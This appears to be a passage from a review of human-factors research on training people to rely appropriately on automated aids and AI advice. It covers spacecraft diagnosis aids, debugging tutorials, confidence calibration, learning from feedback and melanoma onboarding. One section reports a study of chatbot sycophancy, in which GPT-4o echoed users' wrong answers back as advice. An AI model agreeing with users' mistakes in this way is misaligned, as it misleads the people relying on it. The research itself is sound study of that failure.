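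The groups were tiny. Judging from the percentages, eight of ten warned students and two of eleven trained students overlooked the first fault the aid missed. Even so, the difference was too large to put down to chance. The gap disappeared at the second missed fault, presumably because the warned students had by then experienced a failure themselves. But most of them had let the cabin reach a critical state before learning that lesson.

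### Learning about one failure doesn't teach another

The training had no effect on how students treated the aid's diagnoses. Both groups checked about 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis. At the end, 74% of all students followed the wrong diagnosis, in almost equal numbers from each group.

An earlier experiment in the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse pattern. Some trainees experienced wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Afterwards they checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been warned that failures were possible, but they didn't look at the system any more often when no alarm was on.

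About 21% of the 24 participants in that experiment followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. That is only five people, so the experiment could hardly show whether the extra checking led to fewer wrong decisions. The training alone doesn't explain the low figure. If the half who had only been warned had followed the wrong diagnosis 74% of the time, as in the later experiment, the overall figure would have been at least 37%. The rate at which people follow bad advice evidently varies a lot between experiments, even on nearly the same task, so comparing groups within one experiment is more informative than looking at the rate itself.

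Bahner and colleagues regard the narrow effect as desirable, because users should distrust only the part of an aid that fails. It is also a little surprising, because distrust spread from one function of a system to another in an earlier study by Muir and Moray that they cite. Perhaps the spacecraft students' distrust did not spread because each function called for a different precaution. They would watch the system between alarms if they distrusted the alarm, and check readings after an alarm if they distrusted the diagnosis.

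Because the effect is narrow, Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function the aid performs. We don't know whether the effect is as narrow for regions. If it is, a doctor who had practised on the X-ray aid's mistakes with children would be no more careful about a weakness the course had left out.

### One wrong diagnosis at the start

A larger experiment gives better evidence that encountering a failure changes users' decisions as well as their checking. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*) gave 88 engineering students a more automated version of the same aid, which carried out the repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis. The aid was always right during training. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, adds that all the students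 were told that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check a diagnosis before confirming it.

For half the students, the very first diagnosis in the real session was wrong. Everyone then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a final wrong one. These are the numbers of students who followed it, out of 22 in each cell:

| | No earlier failure | Wrong diagnosis at the start |
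|---|---|---|
| After 5 correct diagnoses | 6 | 0 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 3 | 2 |

In total, 9 of the 44 students who had not met an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. The researchers report p < 0.03, but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives about 0.05, so the result is only suggestive. Almost all of the difference came from the shorter sessions, and the numbers are too small to show whether the benefit had worn off in the longer ones.

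The early failure also happened during use, not during training. The experiment therefore supports the idea that experiencing an error has more effect than hearing about one, but it doesn't show that experiencing one in training works as well. Trainees may treat a staged error as part of the exercise.

Manzey and colleagues explain the effect with two opposing processes. Each time the aid is right, the user trusts it more and has less reason to check it. Skipping a check usually does no harm, because the aid is usually right, so the user skips more checks. A failure has a much stronger effect in the opposite direction.

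The students' reported trust closely matched this account. It fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But throughout the session, students who had experienced the failure checked the aid more than the others did. They opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and took no measurably longer. This is close to what a trainer would want, since they kept checking the aid even after they trusted it again.

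There was less support for the other half of the explanation, that students who had never seen the aid fail would check less and less as correct diagnoses accumulated. Their checking stayed steady. Fewer of them followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop, and Manzey and colleagues note that at work it would have months or years.

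Every student in both experiments received a warning, so the results show what experience adds to a warning, but not whether the warning itself helped. Eight out of ten warned students overlooked the first fault the AI missed, which suggests that the warning did little, but an unwarned group might have done even worse.

### Why people check and still follow wrong advice

Many people who followed a wrong diagnosis had done all the checks needed to detect the error. In another experiment in the 2012 paper, 18 students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis. Seven had skipped some of the readings needed to check it. The other 11 had opened all the necessary readings, which plainly contradicted the aid.

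Students who caught the error spent much longer on readings that didn't fit the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no more time on the contradictory readings than on readings that had supported earlier, correct diagnoses. They seem to have gone through the checks routinely without taking in what the readings showed.

Manzey and colleagues tested this idea in the experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings showed. Of the 11 students who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped necessary readings and five had opened them all. Four of those five couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of the four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much lower. The fifth student knew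 the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and couldn't give a clear reason.

Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four couldn't recall the readings they had checked. The researchers call the problem "looking-but-not-seeing". Because the questions came after the decision, some students may have noticed the low flow and then misremembered it to fit their answer. Either way, a record of clicks doesn't show that someone understood the evidence.

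This limits what an instruction such as "always check the aid" can achieve, because a person can obey it just by opening the right screens. None of these experiments tried it, but trainees might do better if they had to say, before looking, which reading would prove the diagnosis wrong. For example, a student who had already named a low nitrogen flow as a sign that the aid was mistaken would find it harder to overlook one.

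The effort a check takes also matters. In the experiment where 18 students followed the wrong diagnosis, students opened more than 90% of the necessary readings on average. Over time they sensibly saved work by dropping readings that were useful but not essential. Their checking became seriously incomplete only for the most complex faults, where verifying a diagnosis meant changing a setting and watching what happened. Students with the most automated version of the aid were especially likely to skip this step. Training may persuade people that a check is worth making, but they may still skip it if it takes too much effort.

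Parasuraman and Manzey's review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), states in its summary that automation bias, the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own search for information, affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is hard to reconcile with the 2012 paper, which Manzey co-wrote and which suggests that experiencing failures may be an effective countermeasure. The two claims are consistent only if "prevented" means eliminated. Two of the 44 students who had met a wrong diagnosis still followed the next one, and two of the 11 who had practised with missed alarms still overlooked one. Training that reduces such errors without eliminating them could still be worthwhile.

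### Practising on an AI's mistakes

A trained student could verify the spacecraft aid's diagnoses. Many AI aids give advice that the user can't verify, and the best-documented attempt to train people on such an aid's errors did not work. In that study, He and colleagues had people look for faults in an AI's advice on whether hotel reviews were fake, an idea they borrowed from the way programmers debug code.

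The AI highlighted the ten words that had most influenced each prediction. In training, participants read eight reviews with the AI's predictions and highlights. For each review, they corrected any highlights that seemed wrong and said whether the prediction was right, then saw the correct answer and any corrections they had missed. The AI was right on four reviews and wrong on four, and in each group the highlights were informative for two reviews and unhelpful for the other two. This mix was meant to teach participants that both the predictions and the highlights could be unreliable.

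The experiment had 234 participants. They all judged ten reviews before the training and ten after it, giving a first answer alone and a final answer after seeing the AI's advice. A control group judged eight ordinary reviews, without feedback, in place of the training. The other three groups debugged the same eight reviews in different orders: random, the AI's successes first, or its errors first. These are the results before and after training:

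| | All debugging groups | Group that saw errors first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 67% → 63% | 68% → 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | 34% → 28% | 39% → 29% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.38 → 0.30 | 0.43 → 0.29 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.59 → 0.61 |

People who saw the AI's errors first seem to have become more suspicious of its advice without getting better at judging it. Their acceptance of good advice (relative AI reliance) fell by 14 points, while their resistance to bad advice (relative self-reliance) rose by only 2. If the training had taught them to tell good advice from bad, one of these measures should have risen without the other falling.

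He and colleagues conclude that seeing an AI's weaknesses early can make people rely on it too little. Their experiment gives good reason to doubt that debugging helped, but only weak evidence that it did harm. Accuracy fell significantly across the debugging groups, but changes in reliance did not differ significantly among the four groups, one of which had no training. Some of the decline may have been due to tiredness, since participants took about 51 minutes to finish a study that the researchers had expected to last 30.

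The evidence about order is even weaker. The researchers counted the people who were right at least 80% of the time after training, excluding anyone who had agreed with the AI throughout. Fourteen people met this standard in the group that saw successes first, compared with 9 in each of the other debugging groups and 11 in the control group. With nearly 60 people in each group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

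### When suspicion is useful

The two lines of research conflict, most likely because participants could verify the AI's answer in only one of the tasks. A spacecraft student who doubted a diagnosis could check it against the readings, and if it was right, she lost only a little time. A person who doubts the AI's verdict on a hotel review can reread the review, but nothing in it will show whether the AI is right. She can only fall back on her own judgment, which is less accurate than the AI on this task. Always following the AI would have scored 80%, compared with the 63% that participants achieved after debugging.

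No study has tested this explanation directly, and the studies also differ in other ways. The spacecraft students had hours of training in the task, and their aid rarely failed. They also met its failures while doing the task, so they could be misled by them. In the debugging exercise, people inspected the AI's advice without first committing to an answer, and may have found it easier to dismiss its mistakes as irrelevant to them.

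People's initial beliefs also differed. After their first ten reviews, the hotel-review participants greatly underestimated the AI. On average, they thought it had been right on about 5.8 reviews, when it had been right on 8. Their average estimate for their own final answers, about 6.6, was close to the truth. They already rejected most of the good advice they needed, and the training gave them four more reasons to reject it.

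Examples of the AI's successes might have helped them more, just as the soccer example suited the learner who never deferred. A trainer could find out which lesson people need by giving them a few cases before the course and seeing whether they mostly follow bad advice or reject good advice. Some people may instead need to learn about their own ability, which requires a different tutorial.

The number of errors in the course also matters. He and colleagues made the AI wrong on half of the training cases, compared with a fifth of the test cases, to encourage a critical attitude and avoid revealing the AI's accuracy. But someone who took the eight training cases as a fair sample would conclude that the AI was no better than chance, and would have good reason to ignore it.

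If an AI is right 95% of the time, a random set of eight cases contains no errors about 66% of the time. A course this short therefore has to show errors more often than they occur if it is to include them reliably. The sensible remedy is to tell users this and give them the aid's true accuracy alongside the chosen cases. In Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiments, people gave a stated accuracy less weight once they had seen the model perform, which suggests that this remedy may not fully work. However, those participants had no reason to think that anyone had picked the cases to make the model look bad.

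### Teaching people that a chatbot tends to agree with them

A fixed set of practice errors can't fully represent sycophancy, a language model's tendency to go along with what the user believes even when the user is wrong, because the user helps to cause the error. Someone who describes her mistaken answer to a chatbot and asks for advice may get the same mistake back and take it as confirmation.

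*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested whether a short course could reduce the problem. Its 60 participants had little experience with chatbots. In each of four imaginary survival scenarios, they ranked items on their own, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final version. The researchers scored the top six places against an expert ranking, giving more weight to the highest places.

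After two scenarios, everyone watched a short general video about AI that included a warning about sycophancy. A second video gave 28 people five tips on writing clear, well-organised prompts. The other 32 learned more about how chatbots agree with users and got five strategies for dealing with it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking the chatbot to criticise their ideas and requesting evidence. Everyone then did the other two scenarios.

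The specific training had no detectable effect on the accuracy of people's final rankings. Accuracy also didn't change noticeably after the videos, so there is no sign that the general warning helped either. But without a group that watched neither video, we can't be sure how people would have done on the later scenarios with no training. People who made better first rankings tended to make better final ones.

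The chatbot's advice also depended on the user's first ranking. These rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that weren't on the experts' list. The more of these items a user included, the more of them the chatbot recommended, so the users who most needed correcting were the least likely to get it. Users whose errors were repeated in the advice ended up with worse final rankings.

The training did make the chatbot much less likely than in the control group to repeat a user's wrong item at the same position in the list. The odds fell to about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been, so a 40% chance, for example, would have dropped to about 15% (with a margin of error from 6% to 33%). But the chatbot was no less likely to include the wrong items somewhere in its advice. Moving a useless item from second place to fifth improves the list slightly, and the user may still choose it.

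Even this improvement may be smaller than it looks. Before the videos, the trained group's chatbot had copied its users more closely than the control group's had, on a related measure that compared the user's and the chatbot's rankings of the wrong items they shared. An unusually high figure tends to fall when measured again, with or without training.

Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that some of the copying happens because a language model is more likely to use words that already appear in the conversation, and has little to do with pleasing the user. Listing an item may therefore make the chatbot more likely to recommend it. If so, asking for the chatbot's own ranking before mentioning yours would help more than asking for criticism. The researchers have not yet analysed which strategies people used, so the result doesn't show whether the advice was ineffective or people didn't follow it.

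The course was also closer to a warning than to the spacecraft training. It explained the failure and told people what to do about it, but it didn't have them submit a mistaken ranking, watch the chatbot repeat the mistake, and see the experts' answer. Comparing such an exercise with the video would test whether people learn more from experiencing this failure than from hearing about it.

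## Does the user also need training about their own ability?

As the X-ray example showed, a user has to compare the AI's accuracy with her own, so misjudging her own can lead her to the wrong choice. Feedback can bring people's confidence closer to their real accuracy, but there is little evidence that this helps them choose better between their own answer and the AI's.

Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and four users all know this. Each follows the AI if she thinks it is more accurate than she is.

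| User's real accuracy | What she believes | What she does | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | Ignores the AI | 10 points |
| 80% | 60% | Follows the AI | 10 points |
| 50% | 65% | Follows the AI | None |
| 90% | 75% | Ignores the AI | None |

All four users misjudge their own accuracy by 15 or 20 points. This makes their decisions worse only if the AI's accuracy lies between their real accuracy and their estimate of it. Correcting the last two users' beliefs wouldn't change their decisions.

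Confidence is linked to how people treat advice. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), 121 people read short summaries of companies' calls with analysts and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall. When the AI then disagreed, people switched to its answer 23% of the time if they had been confident and 42% if they had not. The AI's stated accuracy, which was either 51% or 80%, made a significant difference only when people were confident. When they were unsure, they followed an AI described as 51% accurate in 40% of disagreements. This does no harm if they are guessing, but it can make their predictions worse if they know more than they think.

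Takayanagi and colleagues estimate that shaping people's confidence could improve team performance by nearly 50%. This is an upper bound, not the result of any training. It assumes that a designer could make people unsure whenever the AI is right and confident whenever it is wrong, but a designer who knew which predictions were wrong could correct them directly.

### A tutorial about one's own mistakes

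In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested a tutorial meant for people who overrate themselves. The 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions about short passages, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer. They did two sets of six questions, and the AI was right on four in each set.

Everyone answered four more questions between the two sets. For 124 people, these questions were the tutorial. They saw the correct answer to each question and, if they had answered incorrectly, an explanation of why their choice was wrong and the other was right. The AI was wrong on two of the four, so they also saw it make mistakes. The other participants got no feedback. Some people in both groups also saw highlights of the phrases behind the AI's advice, but the highlights made no significant difference.

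After each set of six, people guessed how many of their final answers were right. In the first set, 101 people guessed too high. Their final answers were right 45% of the time, compared with 61% for people who guessed correctly and 72% for people who guessed too low. Those who guessed too high also switched to the AI's answer in only 32% of disagreements, while the other two groups switched in about half.

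Gaole He concludes in the dissertation *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) that misjudging one's own competence can cause underreliance. The figures from the first set also fit the opposite explanation, that underreliance made people appear to misjudge their competence. People counted as overestimators if they scored lower than they guessed, and rejecting good advice lowers the score. They were also guessing how well they did with the AI's help, so their guesses partly reflect what they thought of the AI.

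These are the results before and after the tutorial for the 87 people who took it and had misjudged their first score:

| | Had guessed too high (50 people) | Had guessed too low (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | 31% → 36% | 47% → 48% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.68 → 0.45 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.29 → 0.52 | 0.72 → 0.30 |

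The average gap between people's guessed and actual scores fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, a significant improvement. The overestimators seemed to use the AI better, but none of their gains met the researchers' strict threshold for significance (p < 0.0125). The underestimators became less accurate and did worse on both reliance measures, and all of these losses met the threshold.

He and colleagues suggest that the underestimators learned they were better than they had thought and then overrated themselves, or that seeing the AI's mistakes turned them against it. Either change should have made them follow the AI less. But the underestimators switched to its answer as often as before, and more often in cases where they shouldn't have.

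### How much of this was luck?

A score on six questions depends a lot on luck. Suppose a user is right on 60% of such questions and always guesses that she got four out of six. She will score three or fewer on 46% of sets, averaging 42%, and count as an overestimator. On 23% of sets she will score five or six, averaging 87%, and count as an underestimator. In both cases her expected score on the next set is 60%, with or without a tutorial. Overestimators' scores would therefore rise and underestimators' scores would fall, as in the table, even if nobody had learned anything.

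Luck could also explain the better guesses. The 87 people don't include the 37 who took the tutorial but had guessed their first score exactly. With them included, the average gap in the first set was about 1.17 questions. If the size of a person's error were pure luck, the average gap for the 87 would have fallen from 1.67 to about 1.17 without any tutorial. With the tutorial, it fell to 1.14. Some people surely overrate themselves consistently, so the tutorial may have helped, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

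He and colleagues also calculate that better self-assessment accounted for 59% of the overestimators' gain in accuracy. But they measure self-assessment as a person's guess at her score minus her actual score. An overestimator who scores higher on the second set but repeats her old guess will therefore seem to have improved her self-assessment.

These problems don't affect a comparison of everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't. On the second set, the two groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or on any measure of reliance. The researchers think the tutorial helped overestimators and harmed underestimators, and that these effects cancelled out. But it may have had little effect on either group. To find out, they would need to compare overestimators who took the tutorial with those who didn't, and do the same for underestimators.

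### Confidence in a single answer

A person's accuracy varies from case to case, so knowing her average isn't enough. Suppose she and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question. If she is right with probability p on cases like this, the AI is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, the chance that she is the one who is right is

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

If p is 80% and q is 60%, she is right in 73% of such disagreements and should keep her answer. But if she feels 80% sure when she is right only 55% of the time, she is right in only 45% of them and should switch. She should side with whichever of them is more likely to be right, so her confidence has to be as well calibrated as the AI's.

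Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, compared three ways of calibrating people's confidence. They asked 241 people to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. There was no AI in this experiment. A control group simply made predictions, and the others did one of the following:

- Thinking the opposite: before stating their confidence, they wrote down which details pointed to the other answer and why they might be wrong.
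- Betting: they could stake up to 10 coins on each prediction, and the coins counted towards their pay.
- Feedback: they first made 20 extra predictions and learned after each one whether they had been right, overconfident or underconfident. They then saw a reliability diagram of their own confidence.

The thinking-the-opposite, betting and feedback groups all predicted incomes more accurately than the control group. Thinking the opposite and feedback also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but betting didn't. People found thinking the opposite more demanding than the other methods. The control group was the worst calibrated, yet it rated its own confidence as more appropriate than the thinking and feedback groups rated theirs. Asking users whether they need this training is therefore unlikely to identify those who do.

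### Better reliance or better predictions?

Ma and colleagues then tested feedback with 117 new people, who used an AI that was right in 75% of cases and showed its confidence. The 57 people who had the feedback session first were better calibrated than the other 60. They also gave more accurate final answers and underrelied on the AI less, but overreliance did not differ significantly between the groups.

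Much of this improvement may have come from people making better predictions on their own, not from using the AI better. The trained group was already right 78% of the time before seeing any advice, more often than the AI. Its final answers weren't significantly more accurate than its first ones. When people disagreed with the AI, the trained group wasn't significantly more likely to end up with the right answer. The drop in underreliance is also ambiguous, because people who get better at the task will make fewer errors on cases where the AI is right, even if they ignore it.

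The trained group had practised on 20 extra cases with answers, which could explain its better predictions. But practice can't be the only reason such exercises work, because in the earlier experiment people who did the betting or think-the-opposite exercises also became more accurate without seeing any answers. The researchers suspect that the exercises made people think more carefully. They tested people in the same session, so they don't know how long the improvement lasts. Longer studies of forecasters offer better evidence on that.

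When people disagreed with the AI, training did make them more likely to side with whichever of them was more confident. This is sensible on average, but it can lead to errors even when the AI is well calibrated. The AI was right on nine of its ten high-confidence predictions and six of its ten low-confidence ones. Its confidence was therefore misleading in seven of the 20 cases, where it was either high on a wrong prediction or low on a right one. Trained people made more errors than untrained people on those cases and fewer on the other 13. Ma and colleagues recommend checking the AI's calibration before training the user's. If the AI is overconfident, this training could teach people to defer to it when they shouldn't.

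### Learning the task itself

A designer can also try to raise a user's ability rather than correct her opinion of it. In *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's ability can improve while they use an aid. They recruited 100 people to sort photographs of black birds into four species. Participants took a test of eight photographs, judged 16 more with an AI's advice, and then took another test of eight. By design, the AI was wrong on half of the 16.

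One group saw only the AI's answer. The other also saw correctly labelled photographs of the species the AI had named and of a similar-looking species. People could learn from the photographs even when the AI was wrong.

The researchers analysed data from 94 people. Those who saw the examples got an average of 0.63 more photographs right on the second test than on the first, while the others got 0.19 fewer. The examples therefore helped people learn, though the gain was less than one photograph out of eight. People who saw them also scored higher on relative self-reliance (0.75 against 0.65) and relative AI reliance (0.66 against 0.58), but neither difference was significant.

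Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that learning helps people judge when to rely on themselves. They base this on a statistical model in which people who improved more between the tests were also better at keeping a correct answer when the AI's was wrong. This link was significant across all participants, but not among those who saw the examples, who were the only group that learned anything on average.

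The influence could also run the other way. The second test came after the advice, so people who accepted the AI's wrong labels may have learned them and scored worse. Testing people after they study the examples but before they see any advice would rule this out.

### Should different users get different tutorials?

If the tutorial on logic questions really harmed people who underrated themselves, giving it to everyone would be a mistake. He and colleagues call for personalised tutorials that show the strengths and weaknesses of both the user and the AI. They also cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which a lesson about machine learning reduced overreliance among people who were good at the task but didn't affect people who were bad at it. Ma and colleagues suggest thinking the opposite for overconfident people. They think betting could make risk-takers more confident and cautious people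 less so. But they tested each method on a mixed group and left personalised versions to future work.

Personalising a course requires first finding out what each user needs, and six questions are far too few for that. For someone who is right 60% of the time, a six-question score has a margin of error of roughly 40 percentage points.

The course also shouldn't sort people only by whether they overrate or underrate themselves. A user who underrates herself but is less accurate than the AI already makes the right choice by following it, and raising her confidence could only make her decisions worse. Adding each user's own score to the human-AI card would correct both overconfident and underconfident people, although a single score still wouldn't show the regions where the user is more accurate than the AI.

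Software could instead estimate the user's ability on each case. Ma and colleagues describe an earlier system that did this and adjusted the screen according to whether the user or the AI was more likely to be right. Some users didn't believe its estimates of their ability, which made it less effective. In the share-price study, simple models could predict whether a person would be confident with about 67% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. But predicting that a user will feel confident doesn't establish whether her confidence is justified.

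Researchers could test whether personalising helps by using one set of questions to sort people into overconfident and underconfident groups and another to measure their starting level, so that luck in the sorting doesn't look like progress. They could then randomly assign people in each group to a tutorial for overconfident users, a tutorial for underconfident users, or no tutorial. If personalising helps, people should do better with the tutorial meant for them than with the other one.

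## Does training beat simply working with the AI?

People can learn how far to rely on an AI just by using it, if it makes mistakes fairly often and they find out after each case whether it was right. Training is most likely to beat use alone when errors are rare or when users never see the correct answers. We can't be more definite because many onboarding experiments also gave the trained group more practice, showed them more of the correct answers, or both.

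### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose one group of users takes a 20-minute course before a test, and another group goes straight to the test. If the trained group does better, the course may have taught them where the AI fails, or they may just have benefited from 20 more minutes with the task. To find out which, the second group should spend the same 20 minutes working with the AI on the same number of cases. They should also see the correct answers if the trained group does. Otherwise the experiment may only show that seeing answers helps, and a developer can provide answers without designing a course.

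Several of the experiments described earlier fall short of this standard:

| What researchers compared | Same number of cases? | Same access to answers? |
|---|---|---|
| IntegrAI's traffic-light lessons with no lessons | No | No |
| Feedback on one's own confidence with no feedback session | No | No |
| Debugging an AI's advice with judging ordinary reviews | Yes | No |
| The logic tutorial with the same number of ordinary questions | Yes | No |
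| Spacecraft practice with and without missed alarms | Yes | Partly |
| Chosen examples of fake reviews with random ones | Yes | Yes |

In the last comparison, people who saw chosen examples did no better than people who saw random ones, which were much like ordinary use with the answers provided. But the test didn't measure whether people knew when to follow the AI.

The spacecraft experiment gives training more support. Some students practised with an aid that never failed, which is usually what new users of a good aid experience. They did worse at first than students whose practice included missed alarms. However, the groups were tiny, and the students who practised with missed alarms also got feedback from an experimenter.

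### What people learn from use

In the speed-dating experiments, a model's stated accuracy mattered less once people had seen its score, so experience affects how people use an AI. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can also learn from experience to correct for misleading confidence scores.

The 200 online participants each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI picked as having the most dots, along with its confidence score. They said whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether they had judged it correctly. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

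The AI was right half the time for everyone, but its scores meant different things in each of four groups. The second and third columns give the middle of the range of scores in each group:

| Confidence scores | When the AI was right | When it was wrong | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
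| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence about as well as they learned to use the standard scores. A perfect user would have been right 97% of the time.

People found the reversed scores much harder to use. In that group, 44% still got at most 60% of the last 20 trials right, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Telling them that a lower score meant the AI was more likely to be right might have solved the problem at once, but no group got instructions like this. The experiment therefore shows what people can learn from use, but not whether a sentence of instruction or a calibration table would have taught them faster.

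### How a few errors change a belief

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula that turns the AI's displayed confidence c into the accuracy v that the person expects:

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w · log(c/(1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is the weight she gives to differences between scores. After each case, both change in proportion to how wrong her expectation was.

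In the overconfident group, b started at about 0.62, so people treated a score of 50% as a 65% chance that the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, b fell by 0.46 times the accuracy people expected. One error at a score of 50% would therefore lower b by about 0.30, and people would treat the next score of 50% as a 58% chance. By the end of the experiment, b had fallen to −1.9, and people treated a score of 50% as a 13% chance. This was much closer to the AI's actual accuracy, since the AI was almost always wrong at that score.

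The experiment made learning unusually easy. An AI that is wrong half the time makes about 25 errors in 50 cases, while one that is right 95% of the time takes about 500 cases to make as many. The scores also separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, which real scores rarely do. Because people had no answer of their own to use instead, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have chosen well between their own judgment and the AI's.

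### Learning how reliable an aid is

Without confidence scores, people have to judge an aid from its record. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) analysed three earlier experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. In these experiments, 240 students identified ships on a simulated surveillance display, and an automated aid recommended an answer for each of 120 to 160 ships. After each ship, students saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the aid would be right about the next one.

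In most groups, the aid's reliability changed without warning, in one case from 95% to 55% and back. On average, students' estimates moved towards the true figure but never fully caught up. Part of the shortfall may come from the slider students used, which reset to 50% before every estimate and could have pulled their answers towards the middle.

The latest result also had a large effect on their estimates. Strickland and colleagues compared several models of learning. In the best one overall, a person keeps two running estimates, one slow and one fast. Each moves its own fixed fraction of the way towards the latest result, which counts as 100% if the aid was right and 0% if it was wrong. If the two estimates are far apart, which suggests that something has changed, the person reports the fast one. Otherwise she reports the slow one.

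In the group whose aid was 75% reliable throughout, each answer from the aid moved the slow estimate an average of 1% of the way, and the fast one 44% of the way, toward 100% if the answer was right or 0% if it was wrong. People switched to the fast estimate when the two were more than about 31 points apart. Suppose both estimates stand at 75% and the aid makes a mistake. The slow estimate falls to 74% and the fast one to 42%, a gap of 32 points, so the person now says 42%, although the aid is as reliable as before. If the aid is right about the next ship, the gap shrinks below 31 points and the person goes back to saying about 75%.

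Overreacting to the latest result gives people a worse estimate of a stable aid than counting every past case equally would. But it helps them adapt if the aid changes, for instance after a software update, and a course about the old version can't help them do that.

Some students didn't seem to learn at all. For 83% of the students, one of the models clearly fitted better than the others. Among those students in one condition, the model with no learning was the best fit for nearly half. Students in that condition were told at the start that the aid was 90% reliable. This was true except for a temporary drop to 70%, so sticking with the first estimate wasn't unreasonable.

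These students could learn only how reliable the aid was overall, because its errors were unrelated to the kind of ship. Learning about regions is harder, because users must track the aid's reliability in each one separately. Strickland and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that how well people performed with an AI depended on how simple the conditions for its errors were and whether it always failed under them.

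### Rare errors take too long to meet

Suppose an AI has a weak region that makes up 5% of its cases, and it is wrong on 40% of them. Errors from this region then make up 2% of all cases. If cases arrive at random, the chance of seeing none of these errors in n cases is 0.98ⁿ:

| Cases a user has worked on | Average number of these errors | Chance of having met none |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 36% |
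| 150 | 3 | 5% |
| 300 | 6 | 0.2% |

After 50 cases, more than a third of users have seen no errors from the weak region, and another 37% have seen exactly one. One error is unlikely to reveal a pattern. If the AI is also wrong on 5% of its other cases, a typical user will have seen two or three errors elsewhere, with no sign that the one from the weak region matters more. She would have to work on more than 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least three errors from the region.

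A course could show her ten random cases from the region, with four AI errors and six successes on average. In ordinary use, she would have to work through about 200 cases to see ten from that region. Because the sample is random, it also wouldn't mislead her into thinking the AI always fails there.

How much this matters depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a user working alone is right on 80% of cases in the weak region, and 15 out of 300 ordinary cases come from that region. She makes six errors on those 15 if she always follows the AI, and three if she relies on herself. Learning about the region from a course instead of from 300 cases of use therefore saves her about three errors. This is trivial if she is sorting email, but could matter a great deal if she is reading scans.

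A course also prevents more errors when there are more users, because the developer has to find the weak region only once. Without a course, each user has to find it themselves. If each of 50 users makes three errors in doing so, that is 150 errors.

All of this assumes that users see the correct answers. A user who never sees them would keep losing one correct decision in every 100. The loan officer is in this position with the applicants she rejects, because she never learns whether they would have repaid. A developer who has cases with known answers can teach her what she can't learn by using the AI.

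Working with the AI has an advantage over training when the AI has weaknesses that nobody has found yet. A course can cover only the weaknesses its designer knows about, but a user who gets good feedback may discover others.

### More use can mean more overreliance

Using an AI for longer doesn't necessarily make people more careful. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which 47 people read 50 short biographies and decided each subject's profession with advice from an AI. One group did all 50 in a single session. The other did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart, to reduce the chance that people would stop paying attention.

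As people in both groups went on, they agreed with the AI more, overrelied on it more, and spent less time on each decision. Spreading out the work didn't prevent this, so Zhang suggests that familiarity itself may make people overrely on an AI's recommendations. Alternatively, short sessions may not have been enough to keep people engaged.

People normally get faster with practice, and that isn't a problem in itself, but the rise in overreliance is more worrying. The study had no trained group, so we don't know whether a course beforehand would have slowed the rise or only delayed it.

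### Onboarding and experience in one experiment

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) varied both what people learned in advance and which cases they then saw. They recruited 418 people in the UK to assess an AI that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of skin lesions. Each person saw 15 cases, each with the photograph, the AI's melanoma score, a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI, and a reliability score indicating how closely the case resembled those the AI had learned from.

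Everyone first heard how accurate the system was and learned a standard checklist for spotting melanoma. The researchers then randomly gave each person one of five versions of the onboarding:

- Low information: no examples.
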